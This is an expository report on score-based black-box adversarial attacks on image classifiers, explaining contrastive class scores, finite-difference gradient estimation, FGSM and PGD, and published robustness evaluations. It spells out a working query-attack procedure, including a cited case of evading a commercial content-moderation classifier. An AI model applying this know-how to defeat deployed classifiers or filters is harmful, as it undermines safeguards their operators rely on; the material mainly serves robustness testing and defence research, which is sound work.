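# Finite-Difference Estimation of Adversarial Directions from Class-Score Differences in Black-Box Models

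## What the attacker can see and what it is looking for

Finite-difference estimation of adversarial directions is a method for fooling a classifier without access to its internals. The attacker sends the classifier slightly different versions of one input, compares the class scores it returns, and uses the differences to estimate which small change would most quickly make the classifier favour one class over another. This is the usual way to estimate a slope: evaluate a function at two nearby points, subtract, and divide by the distance between them. It is harder here because an image classifier can be a function of hundreds of thousands of variables.

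Researchers first studied such attacks on networks they ran on their own machines, where they could compute gradients exactly. Deployed models rarely allow this. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that people often reach a deployed model through a cloud interface that accepts an input and returns an output but doesn't reveal the model's parameters or gradients. A query is one input sent to the model, together with the output received, and an attacker can usually make only a limited number of queries.

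### Class scores

An image classifier takes $d$ numbers, the colour intensities of the pixels, and produces one number for each of $K$ classes. For Inception v3, a network that many attack papers use as their target, the input is a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, so $d = 299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$. The raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits, and they can take any real value. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

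$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The second expression is the log-probability. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 5 for "cat", 3 for "lynx" and 0 for "teapot". The probabilities are then about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the log-probabilities are about −0.13, −2.13 and −5.13. In this report, "class score" means either a logit or a log-probability. An attacker who receives only probabilities can take their logarithms to get the log-probabilities.

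What the attacker tries to increase is the contrastive score,

$$S(x) = \text{score}_a(x) - \text{score}_b(x),$$

where $a$ is the class to be raised and $b$ the class to be lowered. For the photograph, with "lynx" as $a$ and "cat" as $b$, $S = 3 - 5 = -2$ in logits. Once $S$ rises above zero, "lynx" has overtaken "cat". "Contrastive score" is a descriptive name. The literature mostly speaks of the margin loss, the logit loss or the Carlini-Wagner loss, and often writes it with the opposite sign: Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, for instance, subtract the best competitor's score from that of the original class, so that their attacker minimises.

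### Adversarial examples and how large they may be

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that the definition is incomplete without the attacker's goal and a limit on what the attacker may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a wrong class the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and they are a more informative test when a dataset contains many similar classes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because an untargeted attack could succeed through a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

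The limit on the change is normally a cap, $\epsilon$, on a norm of the perturbation $v$, the vector of changes to all $d$ coordinates. The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, $\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, while an L-infinity limit lets every pixel change by at most $\epsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known demonstration, in which a perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the class that the network GoogLeNet assigned to a photograph.

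Carlini and colleagues concede that such norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Withstanding attacks within these limits does not show that a model would withstand realistic ones.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants, or to any wrong class if the attack is untargeted. Papers about defences usually report instead the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

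### The direction of fastest gain

The gradient $\nabla S(x)$ is the vector of the $d$ partial derivatives of $S$, one for each input coordinate. The directional derivative along $v$ is the rate at which $S$ changes as the input moves that way, and it equals the inner product of the two vectors:

$$D_v S(x) = \nabla S(x) \cdot v = \sum_i g_i v_i, \qquad g = \nabla S(x).$$

For a small perturbation, $S(x+v) \approx S(x) + g \cdot v$. The attacker wants the allowed $v$ that makes $g \cdot v$ as large as possible, and this $v$ depends on the norm.

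Under an L2 limit the best $v$ points straight along the gradient, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality: $v = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, with a gain of $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. Under an L-infinity limit each coordinate has its own allowance and none competes with another. The sum $\sum_i g_i v_i$ is largest when every term is, and the term $g_i v_i$ is largest when $v_i$ uses its full allowance with the sign of $g_i$. Hence

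$$v = \epsilon\, \text{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot v = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1.$$

Under an L-infinity limit, the sizes of the $g_i$ affect how much the attacker gains but not which direction is best. For the gradient $(3, -4)$, the best L2 direction is $(0.6, -0.8)$ and the best L-infinity direction is $(1, -1)$. If the gradient changes to $(0.01, -4)$, the best L2 direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, while the best L-infinity direction is still $(1, -1)$. This helps an attacker who has to estimate the gradient from noisy measurements, because an estimate of $g_i$ that is wrong by a factor of ten does no harm as long as its sign is right.

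This report uses "gain direction" as a descriptive name for the normalised gradient under an L2 limit and the gradient's sign vector under an L-infinity limit. Optimisation textbooks call it the steepest-ascent direction for a given norm, and papers on attacks tend to write just "the gradient" or "the sign of the gradient". *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) covers both cases by defining the direction as the vector of unit norm that has the largest inner product with the gradient.

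Such a small change to each pixel can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. If the gradient entries have average magnitude $m$, the L-infinity gain is $\epsilon m d$, which grows in proportion to the number of coordinates $d$ even though no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples in general. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If the entries have equal magnitude, choosing signs at random typically moves $S$ by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{d}$, up or down. For an input the size of Inception v3's, that is about 500 times less than the gain direction achieves.

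### One step or many

An attacker with the true gradient can stop there. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes a single step of full size. They wrote it for the loss function used in training; for the contrastive score it reads

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla S(x)).$$

This step is exactly optimal on a model whose logits are linear in the input. Their example was a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. One step with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting point becomes less accurate as the input moves away from it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method is designed to be fast and is not claimed to find the smallest perturbation.

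Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient at each. The name comes from minimising a loss; with $S$ the attacker climbs:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, s_t\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the gain direction at $x_t$, $\alpha$ the length of a step and $\Pi$ the projection, which brings the input back to the nearest allowed point if the step has overshot. For an L-infinity limit the projection clips each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For an L2 limit it shrinks the total displacement to length $\epsilon$ if it has grown longer. Implementations also clip the result to valid pixel values.

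In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better points. This evidence is empirical and comes from two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but PGD has still become the standard attack for comparison.

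Both methods touch the model's interior at one point only, where they ask for $\nabla S$. A white-box attacker gets it from backpropagation, which delivers all $d$ partial derivatives in a single backward pass through the network. An attacker without that access can put an estimate in its place and leave the rest of the loop as it is. The raw material for the estimate is the finite difference

$$D_v S(x) \approx \frac{S(x + h v) - S(x)}{h},$$

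with a small step $h$. It needs nothing except scores, though a full gradient built from such measurements costs many queries.

### Kinds of access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute the exact gradient. With score-based access, the attacker sees class scores or probabilities but no parameters or gradients. Finite differences work in this setting. With label-only access, also called decision-based or hard-label access, the model returns only the predicted class. Finite differences are useless there for most inputs, because a small trial change nearly always leaves the label the same and the measured difference is zero. The attacker has to find the boundary between two classes first and then search along it. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries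 where label-only attacks require thousands. Score-based attacks that estimate a gradient usually need more than dozens.

One strength of label-only attacks is that a defender can do less to disrupt them. Fu and colleagues' defence changes the gap between the two highest scores but keeps the predicted label, and they state that it neither helps nor hinders an attacker who uses only labels.

An attacker can also avoid estimating anything on the target by building a substitute model, attacking it with exact gradients and submitting the result to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input designed to fool one network also fools another with a different architecture or different training data. It is the main option left when the attacker may not query the target at all, a situation that *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calls "no-box".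 An attacker who can query the target will often use its answers to train the substitute.

Transfer depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and the attacker may be unable to check this. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that cleaned each image with a neural network before classifying it. The defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against examples transferred from the undefended classifier, but 0% against PGD run through the cleaning network and the classifier together.

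### Why defenders use query attacks

People who own a model and have its gradients still attack it by query because the gradients may be useless even when the model has as many adversarial examples as before. This is called gradient masking. Rounding the input makes the derivative zero almost everywhere, randomness inside the model makes it vary between runs, and very deep computations can make it vanish or explode. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, and its failure looks like robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. With attacks adapted to each, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

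A query attack can expose the trick because it measures how the score changes over a finite distance and never uses the model's own gradient. A function shaped like a staircase still rises over that distance, even though each step is flat. A white-box attacker can do everything a query attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If the query attack does better, either someone ran the gradient attack badly or the gradients are misleading.

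Uesato and colleagues applied this test in 2018 with SPSA, a finite-difference method that perturbs all coordinates at once:

| Defence and dataset | Accuracy under the comparison attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input, ImageNet | 15% (transfer) | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards the training data, CIFAR-10 | 75% (transfer) | 10% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% (PGD) | 51% |

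The model in the last row has gradients that reliably guide an attack. It was adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples, and the query attack was slightly weaker than PGD against it, as expected. The query attack succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. For the first two rows, earlier evaluations had relied on transfer because gradients through the defence were unavailable or useless. Attacking the whole system removed almost all of the apparent robustness.

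A year later Carlini and colleagues added the test to their evaluation checklist, which recommends running at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack and comparing the results image by image, because an average can hide cases where only the query attack succeeds. The problem persists. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary training, but examples transferred from the ordinary network still fooled it. They conclude that the new training made adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients but did not remove them.

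A failed query attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that models which threshold their scores can block score-based attacks, and that randomised models defeated the gradient-free attacks of the time. Some recent defences are designed to make such attacks fail. Javeri and colleagues propose a wrapper that alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker recovers from them points away from the true one, while the top class stays the same. Testing such a model with score queries alone largely tests the wrapper, so a white-box or label-only attack is also needed to assess the underlying classifier.

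## The contrastive score: the difference between two class scores

The contrastive score is $S(x) = s_a(x) - s_b(x)$, where $s_i(x)$ is the score that the model gives class $i$, $a$ is still the class to be raised and $b$ is the class to be lowered. A classifier picks the highest of all $K$ scores, so a positive $S$ does not always mean that the attack has worked. In an untargeted attack, $b$ is the original class, and it is enough that another class scores higher. A targeted attack works only if the target scores higher than every other class. Suppose a perturbation leaves the target with probability 0.35, the original class with 0.25 and a third class with 0.40. Then $S = \ln(0.35/0.25) \approx 0.34$, but the model predicts the third class.

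Most attacks therefore let a maximum choose one of the two classes. With $y$ for the original class and $t$ for the target, the two forms are

$$S_{\text{untargeted}}(x) = \max_{i \neq y} s_i(x) - s_y(x), \qquad S_{\text{targeted}}(x) = s_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} s_i(x).$$

Each is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner also cap the score. With the sign used here, their loss is $\min\{S(x), \kappa\}$, where $\kappa \ge 0$ is the lead the attacker wants, measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, $\kappa = 5$ means the target must be about $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as its strongest competitor. This function, called a hinge, is flat wherever $S$ exceeds $\kappa$. Both queries of a finite difference then return $\kappa$, so the estimated slope is zero in every direction.

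The flat part of the hinge loss is useful to an attacker who wants a small perturbation. Chen and colleagues minimise the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus a constant times the hinge loss. Once the lead passes $\kappa$, only the size term has a slope, so further steps move the image back towards the original. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ for attacking a network directly and recommended larger values for transfer, because a narrow lead on one network may not carry over to another. With a fixed perturbation limit instead of a size term, the objective doesn't favour smaller changes, and the cap only stops the attack early. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) omit the cap in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. They note that with $\kappa = 0$ it never applies to an input that the model still classifies correctly.

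### Why log-probabilities are enough

An attacker who sees only probabilities doesn't know the logits, but $S$ doesn't require them. Softmax subtracts the same quantity, $L(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$, from every logit to give the log-probabilities, so

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = (z_a - L) - (z_b - L) = z_a - z_b.$$

$L$ changes from one input to the next, but it is the same for both classes within a single query, so it cancels in every measured value of $S$. It therefore doesn't affect the finite differences or the gradient.

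Take a model that returns the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. To raise the second class against the first, the attacker computes

$$S = \ln 0.07 - \ln 0.90 = -2.66 + 0.11 = -2.55.$$

The logits behind these probabilities could be 4.00, 1.45 and 0.60, or 104.00, 101.45 and 100.60. The attacker can't tell which, but the difference between the first two is 2.55 in both cases.

Bhagoji and colleagues used the contrastive score to attack Clarifai's commercial classifier for images unsuitable for work. The classifier returned confidence scores that added up to 1, and they took the logarithms of those scores. The attack changed the classification of 20 of 21 images, four of them only after a change of settings. Because the result is from 2018, it is weak evidence of how well such services resist attacks today.

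The cancellation depends on softmax. Some services instead use the logistic function to give each label an independent score between 0 and 1. The difference between the logarithms of two such scores is not a difference of logits, so the attacker first has to convert each score to a logit with $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Rounding by the model's owner can also produce a probability of exactly zero, which is a problem because its logarithm is minus infinity.

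### How cross-entropy is related to it

Training normally uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, and many attacks simply try to increase it. Differentiating the log-probability gives

$$\nabla(-\log p_y) = -\nabla z_y + \sum_i p_i \nabla z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y),$$

where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. Each bracket is the gradient of a contrastive score, with class $i$ raised against $y$. The cross-entropy gradient is thus a sum of contrasts, each weighted by the rival's probability. In the example with 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the two contrasts get weights of 0.07 and 0.03.

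The weights add up to $1 - p_y$. With only two classes there is a single contrast, and

$$\nabla(-\log p_y) = (1 - p_y)\,\nabla S.$$

The direction is the same as for the contrastive score, but the length shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At $p_y = 0.9$ it is a tenth of the length of $\nabla S$, and at $p_y = 0.999999$ it is a millionth. With exact arithmetic, the shorter length would not matter to an attacker who keeps only the direction or the signs.

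However, computers store numbers to limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. If $S = -20$ in a two-class model, then $p_a \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$, and $p_b$ is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. A trial change that raises $S$ by 0.01 lowers $p_b$ by about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, so the stored value is still 1 and the finite difference is zero.

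The contrastive score still registers small changes in $p_a$ because it contains $\log p_a$. The 32-bit format stores small numbers with the same relative precision as large ones, so it can represent a 1% increase in $p_a$, which the logarithm turns into a change of about 0.01. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential to their attack for a related reason. A well-trained network often assigns nearly all the probability to one class, and the logarithm reduces this dominance while keeping the classes in order.

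### What the difference was worth in practice

Bhagoji and colleagues ran the same finite-difference attack with both objectives on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured every coordinate separately and used only the signs of the estimates. The L-infinity limit was 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. The iterated version took 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. For targeted attacks they drew each target at random from the wrong classes. The attack success rates on two of their networks were:

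| Attack | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, logit difference | Targeted, cross-entropy | Targeted, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, MNIST Model A | 51.6% | 92.9% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| One step, CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 49.1% | 86.0% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Iterated, MNIST Model A | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Iterated, CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 62.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In untargeted attacks, the logit difference performed far better than cross-entropy, even though the cross-entropy attack used a finite-difference step 100 times larger (1.0 instead of 0.01). Bhagoji and colleagues chose the larger step because probabilities respond less to small changes than logits do. In targeted attacks, the two objectives performed almost equally well.

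Vanishing differences would explain both results. This is an inference, but the average perturbation sizes support it. A one-step sign attack changes each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ unless the measured difference is exactly zero. On ResNet-32, a perturbation that changes every coordinate has an L2 length of $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$. The untargeted attack averaged 410 with the logit difference and 217 with cross-entropy, while the targeted attack averaged 437 and 440. On Model A, the corresponding averages were 6.1 and 3.3 for the untargeted attack and 6.1 and 6.0 for the targeted one. The cross-entropy attack therefore used only about half of the perturbation it was allowed in the untargeted setting, where it did badly. The simplest explanation is that the whole estimate vanished for about half the images and the attack worked on most of the others, though the averages can't rule out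 a mixture in which the estimate vanished for some pixels in every image.

Iterating doesn't fix this, because an image whose estimate is zero doesn't move, so its next estimate is also zero. On a wider network, ResNet-28-10, the iterated cross-entropy attack did slightly worse than the single-step attack, at 46.0% compared with 50.1%.

The targeted objective behaves differently because the attacker measures a different probability. To raise $t$ by cross-entropy is to raise $\log p_t$, and

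$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_i).$$

Now the weights add up to $1 - p_t$. At the start, the original class has almost all the probability, so nearly all the weight is on the contrast the attacker wants, between the target and original classes. If the target is the class with probability 0.03 in the earlier example, the weights are 0.90 and 0.07. The measured quantity $p_t$ is also small, and the number format represents small values more finely, so a change in $p_t$ is much less likely to be lost to rounding.

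Bhagoji and colleagues also computed single-step examples with exact gradients on another network and transferred them, which helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of estimating it with finite differences. Against ResNet-32, these untargeted examples succeeded 74.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 76.6% with the logit difference. The large gap was gone, as one would expect if finite differences had caused it. On Model A, the logit difference still did better, at 80.8% against 66.3% for cross-entropy, so there it was probably also a better objective in itself.

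A targeted cross-entropy attack weakens once it has succeeded, because $1 - p_t$ goes to zero as the target's probability approaches 1. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a consistent result: attacks using cross-entropy can't push the logits of an adversarial example beyond a certain limit, while attacks using a logit loss can. This matters mainly to an attacker who wants the target class to lead by a wide margin, for instance so that the example transfers to other models.

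### Numerical error in attacks with exact gradients

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, found that cross-entropy can lose precision even in a white-box attack. They rewrote its gradient so that the contrast between the two highest classes has the coefficient $1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. While the original class still leads, this contrast decides whether an untargeted attack succeeds. If the coefficient is tiny, its product with the contrast may be too small for the number format to represent, or may lose precision to rounding. Their bound on the relative error is a fixed rounding error divided by the size of this product. The bound is pessimistic for backpropagation, because floating-point rounding error usually shrinks with the number being rounded. It better describes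 a finite difference of a probability near 1, where the spacing between representable numbers is fixed.

Their remedy is to multiply all logits by a constant before applying softmax. They choose the constant at each step to make the coefficient of the main contrast as large as possible. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the best constant shrinks the gap to about 1.28 and raises the coefficient, including the constant itself, from about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.014. An attacker who sees only probabilities could do the same with log-probabilities, because the normaliser cancels again.

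Yu and colleagues compared the losses in 100-step PGD attacks on 30 defended models, most of them trained on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the contrastive score, reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy on 18 models and less on 12. The differences were mostly below three percentage points, much smaller than in the 2018 query attacks. The largest exception was a defence based on neural level sets, where accuracy was 79.1% under cross-entropy and 40.1% under the Carlini-Wagner loss. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on all five MNIST models. The rescaled cross-entropy beat the Carlini-Wagner loss on 29 of the 30 models, typically by about one percentage point or less.

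These results weaken any general claim that the contrastive score is the best objective. Yu and colleagues point out that it discards the logits of all other classes, while cross-entropy keeps them. They explain the results by numerical error, but its effect is hard to isolate because, with more than two classes, rescaling the logits also evens out the weights on the rivals. This changes the direction of the gradient even in exact arithmetic, and may account for some of the improvement. The case for the contrastive score is stronger for an attacker who must subtract scores from two queries, because the numerical error is larger.

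### When the rival class changes between queries

The untargeted score $S$ contains a maximum over rival classes, so its slope jumps where the highest-scoring rival changes. If the two queries of a finite difference fall on opposite sides of such a kink, the estimate mixes the slopes of two different contrasts.

Suppose that two rivals are almost level and that an attacker queries at $x - h$ and $x + h$ along one coordinate, with $h = 0.01$:

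| Quantity | at $x - h$ | at $x$ | at $x + h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of rival 1 minus score of $y$ | −3.02 | −3.00 | −2.98 |
| Score of rival 2 minus score of $y$ | −2.98 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Larger of the two | −2.98 | −3.00 | −2.98 |

At $x$, rival 1 leads, and its contrast has slope 2. An attacker who takes the maximum at each query gets $(-2.98 + 2.98)/0.02 = 0$ and concludes that the coordinate has no effect, although a move in either direction would raise $S$. An attacker who uses rival 1 for both queries measures the slope of 2 correctly but misses the steeper gain from rival 2 in the other direction.

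A switch happens only if the trial step changes the gap between the rivals' scores by more than the gap itself. Switches are therefore rare when one rival is clearly ahead or $h$ is small, and common when several wrong classes have nearly equal scores.

Published attacks differ on whether the rival class can change during an estimate. Chen and colleagues take finite differences of a function that includes the maximum over rival classes, so the rival may change from query to query. Bhagoji and colleagues define the rival as the second most likely class at $x$ and use the difference between its score and that of the original class. Fixing the rival during each estimate avoids the kink without extra queries, and the attacker can choose a new rival before the next step. The maximum is more practical if the service returns only the two highest probabilities, because a fixed rival may be missing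 from the response, whereas the maximum can be computed whenever the original class is one of the two.

When the rival is fixed for a whole attack, the runner-up at the start may not be the easiest class to reach within the limit. The thorough solution is to attack each wrong class in turn and keep the best result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, used exact gradients to compare this approach with always using the highest-scoring wrong class as the rival. Attacking each class in turn gave lower accuracy under attack on all 17 defended CIFAR-10 models tested. Accuracy fell from 51.5% to 44.7% on a model with standard adversarial training, and from 69.6% to 43.4% on one trained with feature scattering.

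The comparison is uneven because the attack on each class in turn took 1,000 steps per image, while the attack on the current runner-up took 100. It also doesn't measure how much kinks harm a finite-difference attack, because it used exact gradients, which don't straddle kinks. It does show that an evaluation that only follows the current runner-up can miss many adversarial examples. Covering every class would take a query attacker nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, instead of one, so it is more realistic to try only the few highest-scoring rivals.

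### When one of the two gradients dominates

The gradient of $S$ is the difference $\nabla s_a - \nabla s_b$. Ma and colleagues studied what happens when the two terms, $\nabla s_a$ and $-\nabla s_b$, point in opposite directions and one is much larger. Their example is a classifier with one input variable and two classes. The input starts at 0 in class 1, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the score of class 1 quickly and that of class 2 more slowly. $S$ therefore rises to the right, and the attack moves the input to +2, where the model still classifies it correctly. At −2 the model would have chosen class 2. Following the slope of class 2's score alone would move the input in that direction, but the larger slope of class 1's score outweighs it.

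The gradient of $S$ is exact in this example, but it gives the direction of fastest gain at the starting point, which is a poor guide to what lies two units away. A finite-difference attack has the same problem, and better estimation would not help because the problem comes from $S$ itself.

To see how common this is in real networks, Ma and colleagues defined a gradient imbalance ratio. They keep only the input coordinates where $\nabla s_a$ and $-\nabla s_b$ have opposite signs and split them into two groups according to which of the two is larger in absolute value. They then sum the absolute entries of $\nabla S$ in each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means the groups balance. For example, if $\nabla s_a = (1, 3, -1)$ and $-\nabla s_b = (-4, -1, -2)$, the third coordinate drops out because the signs agree. The first two fall in different groups and contribute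 3 and 2, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

Several defences had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. On four of these defences, PGD succeeded more often when it raised only the rival's score than when it raised the whole contrastive score. On the model with standard adversarial training, raising only the rival's score weakened the attack, as expected.

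One cause is label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes instead of giving it all to the right one. This keeps the wrong classes' scores close together and their gradients small. Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without it. Without adversarial training, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.9%, but an attack designed for imbalance brought it back to 0%. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under the stronger attack barely changed, from 44.7% to 44.5%. The apparent gain in robustness was an artefact of the objective. Because smoothing keeps the rivals' scores close together, it should also make rival switching more frequent, though the experiments don't measure that.

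The stronger attack, margin decomposition, works in two stages. For the first 20 of its 100 steps it either raises the rival's score or lowers the original class's score, alternating between restarts. It then climbs the full contrastive score for the remaining 80. Ma and colleagues applied the same two stages to the query attack SPSA on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The success rates on three defences with strong imbalance were:

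| Defence | PGD | SPSA | SPSA in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 27.5% | 24.8% | 40.3% |
| Feature scattering | 31.4% | 28.2% | 45.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 40.1% | 37.9% | 48.8% |

Both versions of SPSA used the same settings, 8,192 samples for each of 100 iterations, so the improvement came entirely from the objective. The two middle columns also show how the usual check for gradient masking, which looks for query attacks that beat PGD, can fail. Query attacks did not beat PGD here, but the robustness was still overstated because both attacks maximized the same misleading function.

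An attacker who sees only probabilities can't copy the first stage exactly, because the normaliser cancels in a difference of two scores but not in a single score. Raising $\log p_a$ alone is the targeted cross-entropy objective, which also depends on the other classes' logits. Subtracting the average log-probability of all classes from $\log p_a$ removes the normaliser and leaves the logit of class $a$ minus the average logit. This approximates the single score if the average changes little, but the SPSA experiment doesn't test this substitute.

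The decomposition is largely unnecessary when an attack takes on one fixed rival class at a time. Ma and colleagues ran both their method and an existing attack this way, and the resulting accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on 13 of the 17 models and by at most 1.5 points on the others.

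## Estimating the gradient one input coordinate at a time

The simplest way to estimate the gradient of the contrastive score is to change one input coordinate slightly, record how much $S$ changes, restore the coordinate and move on to the next. According to Ilyas and colleagues, ZOO, the 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, was the first to use finite differences in this basic form against black-box classifiers. Bhagoji and colleagues developed a similar attack independently.

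### Forward and central differences

Let $u_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $x + h u_i$ is the input with $h$ added to coordinate $i$. A forward difference compares the changed input with the original:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{S(x + h u_i) - S(x)}{h}.$$

A central difference moves the coordinate by the same amount in both directions:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{S(x + h u_i) - S(x - h u_i)}{2h}.$$

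A Taylor expansion shows how far each estimate lies from the true slope. With $S'$, $S''$ and $S'''$ for the first three derivatives of $S$ along coordinate $i$,

$$S(x \pm h u_i) = S(x) \pm h S' + \frac{h^2}{2} S'' \pm \frac{h^3}{6} S''' + \dots$$

Putting this into the forward formula gives

$$\hat g_i = S' + \frac{h}{2} S'' + \frac{h^2}{6} S''' + \dots$$

In the central formula, the terms with $S(x)$ and $S''$ are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

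$$\hat g_i = S' + \frac{h^2}{6} S''' + \dots$$

The forward-difference error is of order $h$ and the central-difference error is of order $h^2$. If $S$ is smooth and the model returns exact scores, dividing $h$ by ten divides the forward-difference error by about ten and the central-difference error by about a hundred.

### An example with two coordinates

Take a two-class model with two inputs and the contrastive score

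$$S(x_1, x_2) = -1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_1^3.$$

The input is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the attacker uses $h = 0.1$. The queries return:

| Input | $S$ |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1.375 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | −1.084 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | −1.636 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | −1.675 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | −1.075 |

The true slope along $x_1$ is $2 + 3x_1^2 = 2.75$. The forward difference gives $(-1.084 + 1.375)/0.1 = 2.91$, and the central difference gives $(-1.084 + 1.636)/0.2 = 2.76$. Here $S'' = 3$ and $S''' = 6$, so the Taylor terms make the forward estimate too high by $0.15 + 0.01$ and the central estimate too high by 0.01. $S$ is linear in $x_2$, so both formulas give the exact slope of −3.

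Under an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon = 0.3$, the attacker needs only the signs of the estimated gradient, which are plus for $x_1$ and minus for $x_2$. The step leads to $(0.8, 0.2)$, where $S = 0.512$ and the model changes its prediction. The exact gradient would have led to the same point. Under an L2 limit, the forward-difference error would have had a small effect, turning the estimated direction by about 1.6 degrees. The central-difference estimate is off by about 0.1 degrees.

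### From queries to a sign step

The full attack under an L-infinity limit repeats these steps:

1. Query the current input $x_t$. Stop if the model already predicts a class the attacker wants. Otherwise choose the two classes to contrast and keep them fixed for this round.
2. For each coordinate, query the changed copy, or both changed copies for a central difference. Subtract the two class scores within each response to get $S$, then apply the formula.
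3. Move every coordinate by the step length $\alpha$ in the direction of its estimated sign.
4. Clip the result to the perturbation limit and to the range of valid pixel values.

With $\alpha = \epsilon$ and one round, this is FGSM with an estimated gradient, and with smaller steps and more rounds it is PGD. For an L2 limit, step 3 uses the normalised gradient estimate instead of its signs.

Each response contains the scores of both classes, so measuring the contrast takes no more queries than measuring a single score.

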